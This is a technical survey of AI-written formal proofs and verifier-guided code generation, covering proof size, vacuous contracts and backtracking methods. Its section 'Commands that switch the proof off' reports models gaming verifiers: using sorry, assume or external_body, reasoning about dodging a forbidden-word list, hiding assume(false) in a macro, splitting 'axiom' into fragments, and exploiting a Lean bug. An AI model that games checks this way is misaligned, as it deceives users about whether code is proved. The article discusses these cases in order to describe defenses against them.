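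Most of the extra difficulty compared with RISC-V comes from code that runs before `main`, the function where a C program begins. Leip reports that glibc on x86 typically executes about ten times as many distinct instructions in this stage as musl does on RISC-V. During this stage, glibc calls `strcmp`, which compares two strings. The musl version on RISC-V has 14 instructions and four jumps. On the processor that Zellic used, glibc selects a version that compares many characters at a time and has 316 instructions and 45 jumps.

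The theorem states that every run that reaches `main` ends in a specified way. It allows a run to crash during glibc's start-up but restricts what the program may do before the crash, such as what it may print. It also assumes one particular processor model, a single thread, a kernel that grants every memory request, and no interference from outside the program. These conditions are narrower than those of the Anthropic project, and so far Zellic has applied the method to far fewer programs. But most Linux servers use this processor and C library.

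In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof Code, a system of agents that write proofs in Lean. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, report that the agents verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to the machine instructions. Even if the protocol's design is secure, a programming mistake could leak messages, so it is important that the proof covers the compiled code.

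According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the agents worked on a small test program that sets up sessions between two people and exchanges messages, so the proof doesn't cover the rest of Signal's library or the whole app. Still, a security guarantee is harder to state and prove than the absence of crashes, since a program can run without crashing and send a message with the wrong key.

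### Proving a copy of the program

It takes less work to rewrite a program in the proof assistant's language and prove things about the copy. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, November 2026) describes using Claude Opus 5.5 to do this for CPython, the C program that runs almost all Python code.

One of the functions calculates how many numbers a Python range contains. For a positive step, the C code returns

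1 + (*hi* − 1 − *lo*) / *step*.

The range from 0 to 10 in steps of 3 therefore has 1 + 9/3 = 4 elements, which are 0, 3, 6 and 9. C does this calculation with unsigned 64-bit integers, which wrap around at 2⁶⁴, while Lean's integers have no limit, so the Lean copy replaces each addition and subtraction with a function that wraps around the same way.

In this project, an agent first copies each C function into Lean line by line. The software then compares the copy with real Python on tens of thousands of inputs. The agent starts on proofs only after this comparison, and a second agent has to check the work before the function counts as done. By early November, 4,071 functions had passed, and the project had covered about 16% of CPython.

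The work led to 418 bug reports. Most are minor, but about 55 describe faults that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. Some involve cases a tester might not think of, such as an object that changes a dictionary while Python is searching it.

Lean's kernel checks the theorems about the copy, but only tests check that the copy matches CPython's C code. If the two differ on an input that nobody tested, a theorem proved about the copy can be false of Python. Proofs about compiled code avoid this problem, though they depend on the machine model being right.

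A partial copy can be enough for finding bugs. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a report from Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny asked Opus 5.5 to formalize the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, using Lean and sometimes TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes, some for race conditions, in which the result depends on the order of events. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, consider this an excellent way to find bugs. They add that it doesn't show whether the code is correct, and that the hard part is now choosing the specification and the model.

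### A program that Claude wrote and proved

In the projects above, the model had to prove things about existing code. In another part of the Anthropic project, Claude wrote the program as well. OpenNET describes an interpreter for a subset of Python, written in Rust, with a Verus proof that the interpreter follows Python's rules.

A model that writes both the program and the proof has more freedom than one that has to verify existing code. If a loop is hard to prove correct, the model can replace it with a slower or simpler one, as Bursuc and colleagues allowed in their benchmark. It can also keep functions short and give each one a contract. With libexpat, by contrast, it has to find an invariant for the original programmer's loop after a compiler has rearranged it.

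Deciding what to prove is the harder part. A no-crash theorem would be nearly worthless for a new interpreter, since a program that ignores its input and exits would satisfy it. The interpreter needs a specification of what each Python program should do, and no official one exists. Andrews and Zhang note that Python has a reference manual, but that in practice CPython's behavior defines the language.

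The project therefore used both a proof that the Rust code follows a written set of rules and tests that compare the interpreter with CPython. OpenNET reports that the interpreter and CPython gave the same result on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs. They differed on the remaining 850 or so, all of them unusual cases that the project already knew about. If the proof is right, these differences come from the rules and not from the Rust code.

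### How large the proofs are and what they cost

Machine-written proofs are enormous compared with the code they are about.

| Project | What the proof is about | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 239 compiled harnesses in 123 libraries | about 180 million lines of Rocq |
| Kohli and Chaudhuri | core protections in a compiled Signal test program | over 3 million lines of Lean |
| Andrews and Zhang | Lean copies of CPython functions | 613,318 lines of Lean |

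Published line counts differ for the first two. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) and OpenNET both give 180 million for the Anthropic project, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) mentions a billion. OpenNET also reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. At that length, 239 harnesses would come to about 143 million lines, so 180 million is much more plausible than a billion. For the Signal proof, EconoTimes gives 6.5 million lines, about twice DeepMind's own figure. The two counts may cover different files.

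The 18,000 machine instructions needed 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 lines each. A person has to read only the theorem and the machine model, and Leip points out that the work on the machine model is done only once, since every program uses the same one.

The number of lines in a proof gives a rough minimum for its cost. Suppose a line takes ten tokens and a million output tokens cost $25. Writing 600,000 lines once would then take 6 million tokens and cost $150, and all 180 million lines would cost about $45,000. The real cost is likely to be several times higher, because failed attempts, reading the code and reading error messages also use tokens. Using scripts to generate some of the repetitive parts would lower the cost.

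Even a bill many times that size would be small beside years of work by experts.

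## What a passed verification leaves unproved

Dafny accepts this method, which should return the largest number in a list:

```dafny
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
  ensures r >= 0
{
  r := 0;
}
```

`Max` returns 0 for the list `[5, 3, 7]`. The proof is valid because the postcondition only rules out negative results. A correct version of `Max` would fail verification because it would return −2 for `[-4, -2]`.

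Proofs have become cheap. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* that Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 theorems about the VeriContest benchmark's programs, at a median cost of $1.20 each. A verified program is now more likely to go wrong because of what its contract leaves out.

### Three meanings of "verified"

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, point out that a single acceptance rate hides three separate questions:

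1. Did the verifier accept the program?
2. Does the contract refer to the specification?
3. Does the specification describe what the user wanted?

The second question arises because some systems keep the specification in its own file. For `Max`, that file might define a predicate (a named condition that is true or false) called `MaxCorrect`, which requires that `r` is in the list and that no element is larger. The definition has no effect unless the method's postcondition uses it, so Dafny would accept the `Max` above even if `MaxCorrect` were defined correctly. Vempaty and colleagues therefore check that at least one postcondition refers to something in the specification file, which takes under 10 milliseconds.

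They ran this check on a system that Yue Li and colleagues published in 2025, rebuilt with Claude Opus 4.7. The model writes a program in Dafny, and once Dafny accepts it, the system translates it into Python.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs attempted | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Share that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Share of accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
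| Share of accepted programs whose postcondition names part of the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny still checked basic properties, such as whether each method terminates, but it proved nothing about the answers.

The prompt probably explains most of this, because it contained no instruction to write postconditions. The model followed the prompt's worked example, which is a method with no postcondition and then `expect` statements that give sample inputs and outputs. Dafny assumes that `expect` statements are true during verification and tests them only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues blame the use of acceptance rate as a measure, not the system.

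A missing reference doesn't prove that a contract is empty. The postcondition `r == 2 * x` completely describes a function that doubles a number, but it fails the check because it names no predicate. A contract that names a predicate passes, even if that predicate is defined as `true`. Of the programs written for HumanEval, 92.6% passed its basic tests, so the 1.9% measures how often the proof had anything to do with the specification, not how many programs were correct.

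Vempaty and colleagues' own system, also built on Opus 4.7, rejects any component that fails the check. On a Rust version of MBPP, 1,080 of its 2,080 attempts were fully verified, and 124 of those (11.5%) failed hidden tests. On the LeetCode problems in VeriContest, 229 of 1,545 fully verified attempts (14.8%) failed. A weak specification could explain these failures, but so could a fault in the translation from Dafny to Rust, in the test software or in the tests themselves. The study didn't separate these causes.

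Of the 1,316 LeetCode programs that were verified and passed their tests, only 535 (41%) also had a contract that matched the benchmark's. A contract matched if its precondition was equivalent to the benchmark's and its postcondition accepted right outputs and rejected wrong ones.

### Commands that switch the proof off

A model can also get code past the verifier without proving that the code meets its contract, by using `sorry`, `assume` or one of the exceptions that verifiers make for code they can't analyze.

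| Tool | Construct | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | `assume`, `{:axiom}` | accepts a statement without proof |
| Dafny | `{:verify false}` | skips verification |
| Dafny | `{:extern}` | trusts code from outside the file |
| Verus | `assume`, `admit` | accepts a statement, or the current goal, without proof |
| Verus | `external_body` | trusts a function's contract without checking its body |
| Lean | `sorry`, `axiom` | accepts a statement without proof |
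| Lean | `native_decide` | trusts an answer computed by compiled code |

One such exception can undermine a whole file. *TLA-Verus* (2026) gives the example of an empty Verus lemma marked `external_body` with the postcondition `false`. A proof that uses the lemma can establish any contract, and Verus reports no errors.

Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, describe a repair loop with four defenses against this:

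1. A script confirms that every precondition and postcondition in the original file is still in the new one.
2. A text search rejects `assume`, `{:axiom}`, `{:verify false}` and `{:extern}`.
3. Dafny verifies the file.
4. A second language model looks for tricks that the search can't find, such as redefining a predicate so that it is always true.

The comparison in step 1 would not by itself prevent a model from adding a precondition that excludes the difficult inputs, so a later step has to check for this. When scoring their benchmark, Breen and colleagues also require the supplied specification to be unchanged.

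A text search for forbidden phrases is easy to get around if its list is too narrow. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) includes a log in which a model, after its program was rejected for containing `assume false`, noted in its reasoning that the list didn't explicitly rule out an ordinary `assume` and considered using one instead. A program can also hide a forbidden phrase from the search. *TLA-Verus* lists a macro that expands into `assume(false)`, and *AXLE* (2026) reports a Lean submission that assembled the word "axiom" from two fragments.

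A more reliable check is to have Lean list every axiom that a theorem depends on, including those used by its lemmas. If any part of the proof relies on `sorry`, the list includes `sorryAx`. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes a proof by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B that compiled and passed a search for `sorry`, but had `sorryAx` on its list. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports at least three claimed proofs from the DeepSeek-Prover-V2 models that relied on a bug in older versions of Lean. The bug allowed a tactic called `apply?` to report success even though the kernel had never checked the theorem.

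Serbanuta and colleagues allow only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out `sorry`, new axioms and `native_decide`. They also require the theorem to match, byte for byte, the one the agent received, and they check every proof again in a fresh copy of the project. Verus has a `--no-cheating` option that rejects a list of exceptions specific to Verus. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) used this option to build and score *VeriContest*.

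With measures like these, a user can be confident that a model really proved its theorem. But `Max` contains no forbidden construct, so it would pass all of them except perhaps a review by a second model.

### Running the contract on right and wrong answers

Post2Exe, a tool by Xie and colleagues, tests the postcondition itself. It turns the postcondition into a small program that takes an input and an output and returns true or false. For `Max`, the results would be:

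| Input | Output | Correct? | `r >= 0` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[5, 3, 7]` | 7 | yes | true |
| `[5, 3, 7]` | 0 | no | true |
| `[-4, -2]` | −2 | yes | false |

The second row shows that the postcondition is too weak, and the third that it also rejects a correct answer.

Xie and colleagues produced wrong outputs by running deliberately damaged versions of correct programs and by altering correct outputs directly. A typical problem had about 2,600 wrong outputs. Experts had already reviewed the contracts, but Post2Exe still found 60 incomplete ones among the benchmark's 1,006 problems. One incomplete contract, for a program that finds the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, accepted −9 and −8 as positions.

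Post2Exe could convert 85% of the postconditions. It can't run a condition that ranges over infinitely many values, so people had to review the rest. It also needs correct answers to compare against. Xie and colleagues had programs that a contest website had already accepted, but someone asking a model for new code may have only a few examples.

Any set of examples also leaves gaps. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured them by taking contracts known to be correct and changing each in a known way. Its test cases detected 771 of 943 changes, including 334 of 415 weakened postconditions. They missed one deletion of the precondition `N > 0` because every invalid input in the tests also broke another precondition.

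Wang and colleagues applied the same kind of tests to 7,081 contracts for existing programs. Models had written the contracts, along with proofs that Verus had accepted. The tests found a fault in 23.6% of the contracts. Of those that passed every available case, Verus could prove only 63.2% equivalent to a reference contract. The others aren't necessarily wrong, because a failed proof doesn't show that two contracts differ. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, are also well behind today's best.

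*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) used harder test cases, which contestants on the programming site Codeforces had devised to break each other's solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote contracts that passed all the tests for 77.8% of 581 problems. A language model used to judge the contracts missed 26% of the failures that the tests had caught, so another model's opinion is a poor substitute for running the contract.

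### Checking a contract without a reference

Zeng, Che and colleagues (2025), in *VeriEquivBench*, propose a test that needs neither right answers nor a reference contract. Ordinary verification shows that the program's result is one the contract allows. Their equivalence score also requires a proof in the other direction, that the contract allows no other result. For `Max`, the extra check would look like this:

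```dafny
method CheckMax(nums: seq<int>)
  requires |nums| > 0
{
  var guess: int := *;
  assume guess >= 0;
  var r := Max(nums);
  assert guess == r;
}
```

The `*` stands for an arbitrary value, and the `assume` line limits it to values that the postcondition allows. The last line requires this value to equal the result of `Max`. Dafny can't prove that, because `guess` could be 5 while `r` is 0. Dafny checks a method call using only the called method's contract, so the check can succeed only if the contract allows only one result for each input. The condition in `MaxCorrect` allows only one, because a list has only one largest value.

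But a program that returns 0 with the postcondition `r == 0` would also pass. Zeng and colleagues saw something similar when they tested GPT-5 on new problems. It wrote a matching program and contract for only 2.65% of them, the highest rate of the three commercial models, and often did so by writing a simpler program than the user had asked for. Zeng and colleagues therefore add a second step, in which a model translates the contract back into English so that the user can compare it with the request. The score also penalizes contracts that rightly allow several answers, such as one for finding any shortest route between two places.

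Clover (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) compares the code, the contract and the English description. It checks each pair in both directions, for six checks in all. One is ordinary verification. In each of the other five, a language model reconstructs one text from another alone, and Clover compares the result with the original. For `Max`, the model would write a contract from the description "returns the largest number in the list". Dafny would then fail to prove that contract equivalent to the original, `r >= 0`, and Clover would reject the program.

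Sun and colleagues tested Clover with GPT-4 on 60 textbook programs and 240 versions with deliberate mistakes. Clover accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs, and 52 (87%) when each check had ten chances to pass. It rejected every faulty version. It also found six faulty programs among 50 that people had translated into Dafny by hand.

These programs were all very small, and some of the checks are individually weak. When GPT-4 compared two descriptions, it often overlooked missing or added information if the two didn't contradict each other. Clover also requires a description precise enough to determine one answer for every input. If the description is ambiguous and the model misreads it the same way each time, the wrong program could pass all six checks.

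### Reading the contract

A person still has to confirm that the contract describes what they want, and even experts make mistakes here. Sun and colleagues found wrong specifications in 10% of a set of 50 expert-written Dafny programs, and Zeng and colleagues later found nine more programs with an ambiguous specification or faulty code. One contract, for a method that changes an array, didn't require the array's length to stay the same. Wang and colleagues flagged 61 of their 762 reference contracts as suspicious, and reviewers judged 36 of those probably defective.

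Reading a specification instead of the program doesn't always save a reviewer much work. In VeriContest, the median specification has 26 lines and the median program has 33, so reading either would take about the same time. The reviewer can skip the proof, which is typically another 94 lines.

Whether the model writes the contract before or after the code also matters. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined contracts that models wrote for faulty code. When a wrong contract let the faulty code pass, it was more often because the code had misled the model than because the contract was too weak. Writing and reviewing the contract before the code exists avoids this.

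### What else has to be right

Even a perfect contract gives a guarantee only if the rest of the trusted base is correct. With Dafny or Verus, that includes the SMT solver and the software that turns the program into formulas, both much larger than Lean's kernel.

The proof also has to be about the right program. Serbanuta and colleagues translate Rust into Lean with software that nobody has proved correct. They tested it by running both versions of 105 programs on 19,555 inputs, and the outputs always agreed. The risk of a mistranslation is greater when a language model does the translation. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude for a TLA+ model of how the database Etcd implements Raft, a method for keeping several computers in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the model from the original Raft paper. That model passed every check but had little to do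 with Etcd's code.

A proof about source code also assumes that the compiler translates the code correctly, and compilers have many bugs. One solution is to use a compiler with its own correctness proof, such as CompCert for C. Another is to prove properties of the compiled program, as Anthropic did. This removes the need to trust the compiler, but Keles points out that the trusted base is still huge, because it includes mathematical descriptions of the processor and of how Linux runs a program.

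The proof also assumes that outside libraries work as specified. If `Max` called a sorting function marked `{:extern}`, Dafny would assume that the function met its contract without checking it. A bug in the library could then cause a wrong result even though every step of the proof was valid.

Contracts rarely limit time or memory. Breen and colleagues translated 127 verified Dafny solutions to easy and medium contest problems into Python and ran them on the original tests. Only 38 passed, while 83 ran out of time and six ran out of memory. None failed with a wrong answer, which was the only kind of failure the specifications covered. Some programs were slow because of the way Dafny translates code into Python, and others because the model had chosen an algorithm that was simple to verify but slow to run.

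### The dispute over what a proof is worth

In 1979, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social processes and proofs of theorems and programs* that program proofs would never be as important to software as proofs are to mathematics. Their main argument was that mathematicians come to trust a proof by reading it, discussing it and using it in their own work, and that nobody would do this for program proofs. They added that verification would be hard to justify and manage because real programs keep changing, small changes can have large effects, and specifications are complex. Program changes are less of a problem now that a model can often write a new proof within minutes, but specifications are still just as complex.

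Leo de Moura, the creator of Lean, sees machine-checked proofs as a basis for trusting AI-written code. His reason, given in an interview with Lorica (2026), *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, is that users have to trust only one part of Lean, its kernel. Users can also export a proof and run it through other checkers. Two of these have themselves been verified, and a third is in progress.

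Tolmach and Klaus agree that a checked proof settles whether a theorem follows from its definitions, but they object when nobody has reviewed the definitions. In one example, a model had to formalize the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 45.) The model declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false claim becomes provable. Tolmach and Klaus still think verification is worth the effort. They cite seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C. Its proof covers everything in its specification, but it took experts years of work.

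Keles wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software". Anyone can check a tester's bug report by reproducing the failure, but a proof makes a claim about every possible input, and one mistake in a definition can undo it. People used to assume that a verified system had a meaningful specification because specialists had staked their reputations on it and others had reviewed the work, though Keles notes that those systems still had bugs. AI has now increased the amount of "verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, far more than specialists can review. Keles also doubts that some software, such as a user interface, has a single definition of "correct" to prove.

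De Moura's case is strongest when one short theorem applies to many programs. Anthropic's no-crash statement is an example, since experts can study it and the machine model once and rely on them for all 123 libraries. If every function has its own contract, someone has to get each one right, and both models and experts often get them wrong. Keles proposes naming the proved property along with the program, which takes almost no effort. For `Max`, the accurate claim would be that Dafny has proved it terminates and never returns a negative number.

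## Checking partial programs with compilers and verifiers

Constrained decoding and post-hoc verification differ mainly in how often they check the program. Constrained decoding runs a check at every token to build its mask, while a repair loop checks each finished program once. A check can also run after each line, statement or function. AGDecode's speculative mode already moves toward these less frequent checks by letting an undecided token through and relying on a later check.

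The best frequency for checks depends on how long each one takes and how much text an early mistake can spoil. Suppose a model takes 20 seconds to write a file of 1,000 tokens, with 100 lines and five functions. If each check takes one second, checking after every token adds 1,000 seconds, after every line 100 seconds, and after every function five seconds. A single check at the end adds only one second, but if the model makes a fatal mistake at token 300, it writes another 700 tokens before the check finds it.

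Most compilers and verifiers expect complete code. Dafny, for example, can't check whether a loop preserves its invariant until the model has finished the loop body. A system that checks a partial program has to wait until the code reaches a suitable stopping point or add temporary code to complete it.

### Completing the program for the compiler

*Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) describes a component, called a sealor, that turns an unfinished Rust program into a complete one so that the ordinary compiler, `rustc`, can check it. The sealor is about 5,000 lines of code. Four members of the team had also worked on the TypeScript type checker described earlier, which reimplemented part of a compiler. Doing the same for Rust would be far harder, because the compiler's checking code is about 600,000 lines long.

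Take a function, adapted from their example, that removes an eight-byte header from a message and formats the rest. The model has written this much:

```rust
fn format_mail(mail: &mut String) -> String {
    let header = &mail[..8];
    mail.drain(..8);
    let urgent = header.
```

The variable `header` refers to the first characters of `mail`, and the next line deletes those characters. Rust doesn't allow a program to change a value while a reference to it is still in use. Before the dot, `header` could have been the start of a longer name, such as a function defined later. The dot makes `header` a use of the variable, so no later code can fix the error.

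The sealor produces this program:

```rust
fn format_mail(mail: &mut String) -> String {
    let header = &mail[..8];
    mail.drain(..8);
    &header;
    hole_val()
}
```

It does so in four steps:

1. It copies the finished lines unchanged.
2. It drops `let urgent =` and turns `header.` into `&header`, which uses the variable without assuming what comes after the dot.
3. It adds `hole_val()`, a placeholder that can have any type, in place of the string the function must return.
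4. It closes the brace.

The compiler rejects the sealed program because of the conflict over `mail`. The software maps the error's position back to the unfinished text, interrupts the model, and sends it that text with the error message. The model starts again and can now make a separate copy of the header by writing `mail[..8].to_string()` on the second line.

### Why a program that can be completed is not rejected

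Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues call a sealor complete if every viable prefix compiles once sealed, and sound if every prefix that compiles once sealed is viable.

Soundness matters most for a mask, because the model can't take a token back. When a compiler or verifier checks a partial program, completeness matters more, because a false alarm makes the model throw away good code, while a later check can still catch a missed error.

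To be complete, the sealor keeps only code that would have to be valid in every possible continuation. For example, suppose an unfinished loop body begins with `consume(s);`, which gives away the value of `s`. If the body ended there, the second pass would use a value that no longer exists, and `rustc` would reject the program. But the model's next line might be `s = String::new();`, which fixes the problem. The sealor therefore ends an unfinished loop body with `panic!()`, which stops the program. A second pass is then impossible, so the compiler doesn't report the error.

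Some errors, such as a call to a function the model hasn't defined yet, depend on code that comes later in the file. The software ignores these errors until the model finishes the file. This allows forward calls like the one to `isPalindrome`, which the TypeScript checker rejected, but the software catches a misspelled function name only at the end.

The team proved completeness in Lean for Featherweight Rust, a tiny language that models Rust's rules about references. They also proved soundness for text that ends just after a complete statement. There, the sealed program is one way to continue the text, so if it compiles, a valid continuation exists. For real Rust, they have only informal feature-by-feature arguments and a set of tests.

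### What early compiler errors changed

Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested seven models on translating files from 20 difficult C libraries into Rust and on writing 30 small Rust programs using libraries that had recently changed. They compared ordinary repair, in which the compiler checks each finished file, with a version that also allowed up to ten interruptions during generation. Each method had a total of 20 rounds for translation and 15 for the changed libraries. In the table, the figure before each arrow is for ordinary repair, and the figure after it is for repair with early checks.

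| Model | Translation: failed to compile | Translation: passed tests | Changed libraries: failed to compile | Changed libraries: passed tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.5% → 2.6% | 61.0% → 62.3% | 6.7% → 0.0% | 85.0% → 86.7% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 3.9% → 1.8% | 61.0% → 61.8% | 13.3% → 3.3% | 75.0% → 80.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14.0% → 10.5% | 50.4% → 52.2% | 16.7% → 13.3% | 78.3% → 80.0% |
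| Kimi K2.7 Code | 38.6% → 11.0% | 39.9% → 53.9% | 13.3% → 3.3% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
| GLM 5.2 | 17.1% → 15.4% | 51.3% → 50.4% | 45.0% → 16.7% | 53.3% → 71.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 13.2% → 12.7% | 54.8% → 53.1% | 21.7% → 15.0% | 68.3% → 71.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 36.0% → 35.1% | 30.3% → 33.3% | 43.3% → 43.3% | 48.3% → 41.7% |

Without any feedback, an average of 65.9% of programs failed to compile. The average fell to 20.7% with ordinary repair and to 13.1% when early checks were added. The gains in correctness were mostly small, with a median under two percentage points. In the tests with changed libraries, each model made 60 attempts, so one attempt accounts for 1.7 points. Kimi and GLM each gained much more on one of the two tasks.

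Early checks also saved time. On average, ordinary repair took 233 seconds longer than generation without feedback, while the version with early checks took 135 seconds longer. The model can keep writing while the compiler works, so a check causes a delay only if it finds an error.

The team also replayed 961 faulty files to see when each method would detect the first error. The median delay was 3 lines with early checks, 14 lines when the compiler ran only after each complete function, and 89 lines when it ran at the end. On average, early checks found the error a third of the way through the file and per-function checks found it 40% of the way through, so checking once per function gets most of the benefit.

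### Rolling back to the last good statement

Generative compilation makes the model restart the file after each rejection. Zhou, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiers in the Loop*, keep the part that has already passed. Their system translates C to Rust and JavaScript to TypeScript, and works as follows:

1. The model writes to the end of a statement, block or function.
2. The software turns the text so far into something the compiler can read, and the compiler checks it.
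3. If the check passes, the software saves this point as a checkpoint and the model continues.
4. If the check fails, the software deletes the last statement, adds the error message to the model's context and lets it try again.
5. If the same error keeps coming back, the software deletes the enclosing block, or the whole function if no block is open.
6. After a fixed number of failures, the software gives up on this attempt and passes the code and errors to an ordinary repair loop.

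Step 5 exists because an earlier statement that passed its check may have caused the error. Suppose the model writes `consume(message);` and later tries to print `message`. The first statement is legal by itself, but it moves the value out of `message`, so the compiler rejects the print statement. Rewriting the print statement can't bring the value back. Once the software deletes the whole block, the model can write `consume(message.clone());` and keep the original.

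The main tests used Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. Every method with a repair loop could write up to 16 tokens for each token of the source program, counting tokens it later deleted.

| Share that passed the compiler checks | C to Rust, 300 programs | JavaScript to TypeScript, 150 programs |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no checks during generation | 16.3% | 4.7% |
| One attempt, with checks during generation | 47.0% | 21.3% |
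| Ordinary repair loop | 72.3% | 33.3% |
| Repair loop with checks during generation | 82.0% | 46.0% |

Zhou and colleagues also compared the full system, on 200 of the C programs, with two other ways of using extra computation. Writing 32 separate translations of each program and keeping any that compiled solved 44.5%. A method called S\*, which writes several translations in parallel and repairs each from its compiler errors, solved 75.5%. The full system solved 84.5% and used less than a quarter as many tokens as S\*.

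More of the programs compiled, but they didn't behave correctly more often. When the team ran the Rust translations on test inputs, 8.3% fully matched the C originals, compared with 9.3% for the ordinary repair loop, and the difference wasn't significant. The compiler was the only check during generation, and it doesn't compare outputs. The benefit also wasn't universal, since with Gemma 4 the ordinary loop reached 93.5% on C to Rust and finished ahead when both methods used the full token budget.

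### Searching a tree of partial programs

After a failure, a system can also switch to a different partial program. Tree search keeps several and chooses which to extend next. *VerMCTS* (Brandfonbrener, Henniger and colleagues, 2024) was early to guide this search with a verifier, either Dafny or Rocq. It adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a technique known from programs that play Go.

The model extends a partial program until the verifier can judge it. If the new part passes, it scores +1 and joins the tree. If it fails, it scores −1 and the software discards it. In Dafny, a verdict usually has to wait for a complete function or lemma. The search chooses where to continue by computing a score for each option:

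*p* · *c* · √(ln *N* / *n*) + *v*

Here *v* is the option's average result so far, *n* is the number of times the search has tried it, and *N* is the total number of tries across all options at that point. The square root favors options the search has seldom tried, and the constant *c* sets how strongly. Writing a completely new alternative is always an option, with a value of 0 and a lower weight *p*.

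One of the test problems is to define the factorial function and prove that its result is always positive. Suppose the model first writes this function, with a mistake in the case of 0:

```dafny
function fac(n: nat): int {
  if n == 0 then 0 else n * fac(n - 1)
}
```

A small search might then run like this:

1. Dafny accepts the function, since it terminates and has the right types. It joins the tree as branch A, with a value of 1.
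2. From A, the model writes the lemma below. Dafny can't prove it, because `fac(0)` is 0. The software discards the lemma, and A's average falls to 0.
3. The model tries other proofs. The lemma is false for this function, so every proof fails and A's average sinks toward −1.
4. Writing a new function now has the higher score. The model writes `then 1` instead of `then 0`, and Dafny accepts this as branch B.
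5. From B, the model writes the same lemma. Dafny proves it, and the search ends.

```dafny
lemma FacPositive(n: nat)
  ensures fac(n) > 0
{
  if n > 0 { FacPositive(n - 1); }
}
```

With the paper's settings (*c* = 3, and *p* = 1 for existing branches and 0.1 for new ones) and one initial visit counted for each option, the search makes 13 failed attempts under A before it moves to B. Dafny's error message could shorten the search because it shows which postcondition failed, but VerMCTS uses only the score.

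The method assumes that later text can't fix a part that has failed a check. This is true of most errors, but Dafny lets a lemma use a helper defined later in the file. If the search counts the missing helper as a failure, it discards a prefix that could still become a correct program.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested the method on 15 problems with a 34-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama. Given 5,000 tokens per run, the search succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than repeatedly writing whole programs. In Rocq, writing whole programs never succeeded within that limit.

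*TreeCoder* (Princis, Sharma and David, 2025) is a framework that lets a user combine any of six search methods with any set of checks. Each method repeats four operations: it *expands* partial programs with new tokens, *updates* their scores, *prunes* the ones it no longer needs, and *moves* to the ones it will extend next.

For Rust, the framework follows the most promising program and checks it with rust-analyzer, a tool that code editors use to find errors. Before checking, the framework closes open brackets and adds `todo!()` as a placeholder, a simpler form of sealing. If the check fails, it returns to the start of the line and lowers the score of the rejected text to make the search less likely to repeat it. With CodeLlama 7B, the share of programs that compiled rose from 63.8% to 88.3%, while the average time rose from 4.7 to 21.4 seconds.

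On MBPP's Python tasks, the most useful check was running a few sample tests, which requires a finished program. Accuracy was 32.3% without checks, 34.0% with a syntax check, 47.5% with type checking and 60.0% when the program had to pass the sample tests. Checking a partial program helps only with errors that can be detected before the program is finished, which usually excludes wrong answers.

### Backtracking compared with masking

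| Method | Text lost when a check fails | What the model receives | Access the software needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | one candidate token | nothing | token probabilities |
| Princis and colleagues, Rust search | the current line | nothing | token probabilities |
| Brandfonbrener and colleagues | the latest function, lemma or proof step | nothing | the ability to continue a given text |
| Zhou and colleagues | a statement, block or function | error message | the ability to stop, delete and resume |
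| Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues | the whole file so far | rejected text and error message | text as the model writes it |
| Ordinary repair loop | part or all of the finished file | finished file and all error messages | finished text |

A mask discards the least text, but it can't change anything the model has already written. In the `format_mail` example, the mask would forbid the dot after `header`. The model could then only extend `header` into a longer name, although the mistake is two lines above. Backtracking uses more tokens but lets the model correct the line that caused the error.

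A model that backtracks without an explanation of the error often repeats it, because it continues from the same text with the same probabilities. Zhou and colleagues found that removing error messages during generation reduced the share of 100 C programs that compiled from 85% to 74%. The share fell to 70% when the software stopped at the first error and left all repairs to the outer loop.

The model also has to be able to use the error messages. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' tests, a method that showed the model its verifier errors did worse than writing new programs. Princis and colleagues found that CodeLlama 7B solved 47.5% of tasks when it saw its failed attempts and 57.6% when it tried again without seeing them. Both tests used models from 2023, and newer models are probably much better at repair. Messages from early checks are also shorter, with an average of 5.5 errors in the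 Rust experiments, compared with 13.8 for finished files, where one mistake often causes many others.

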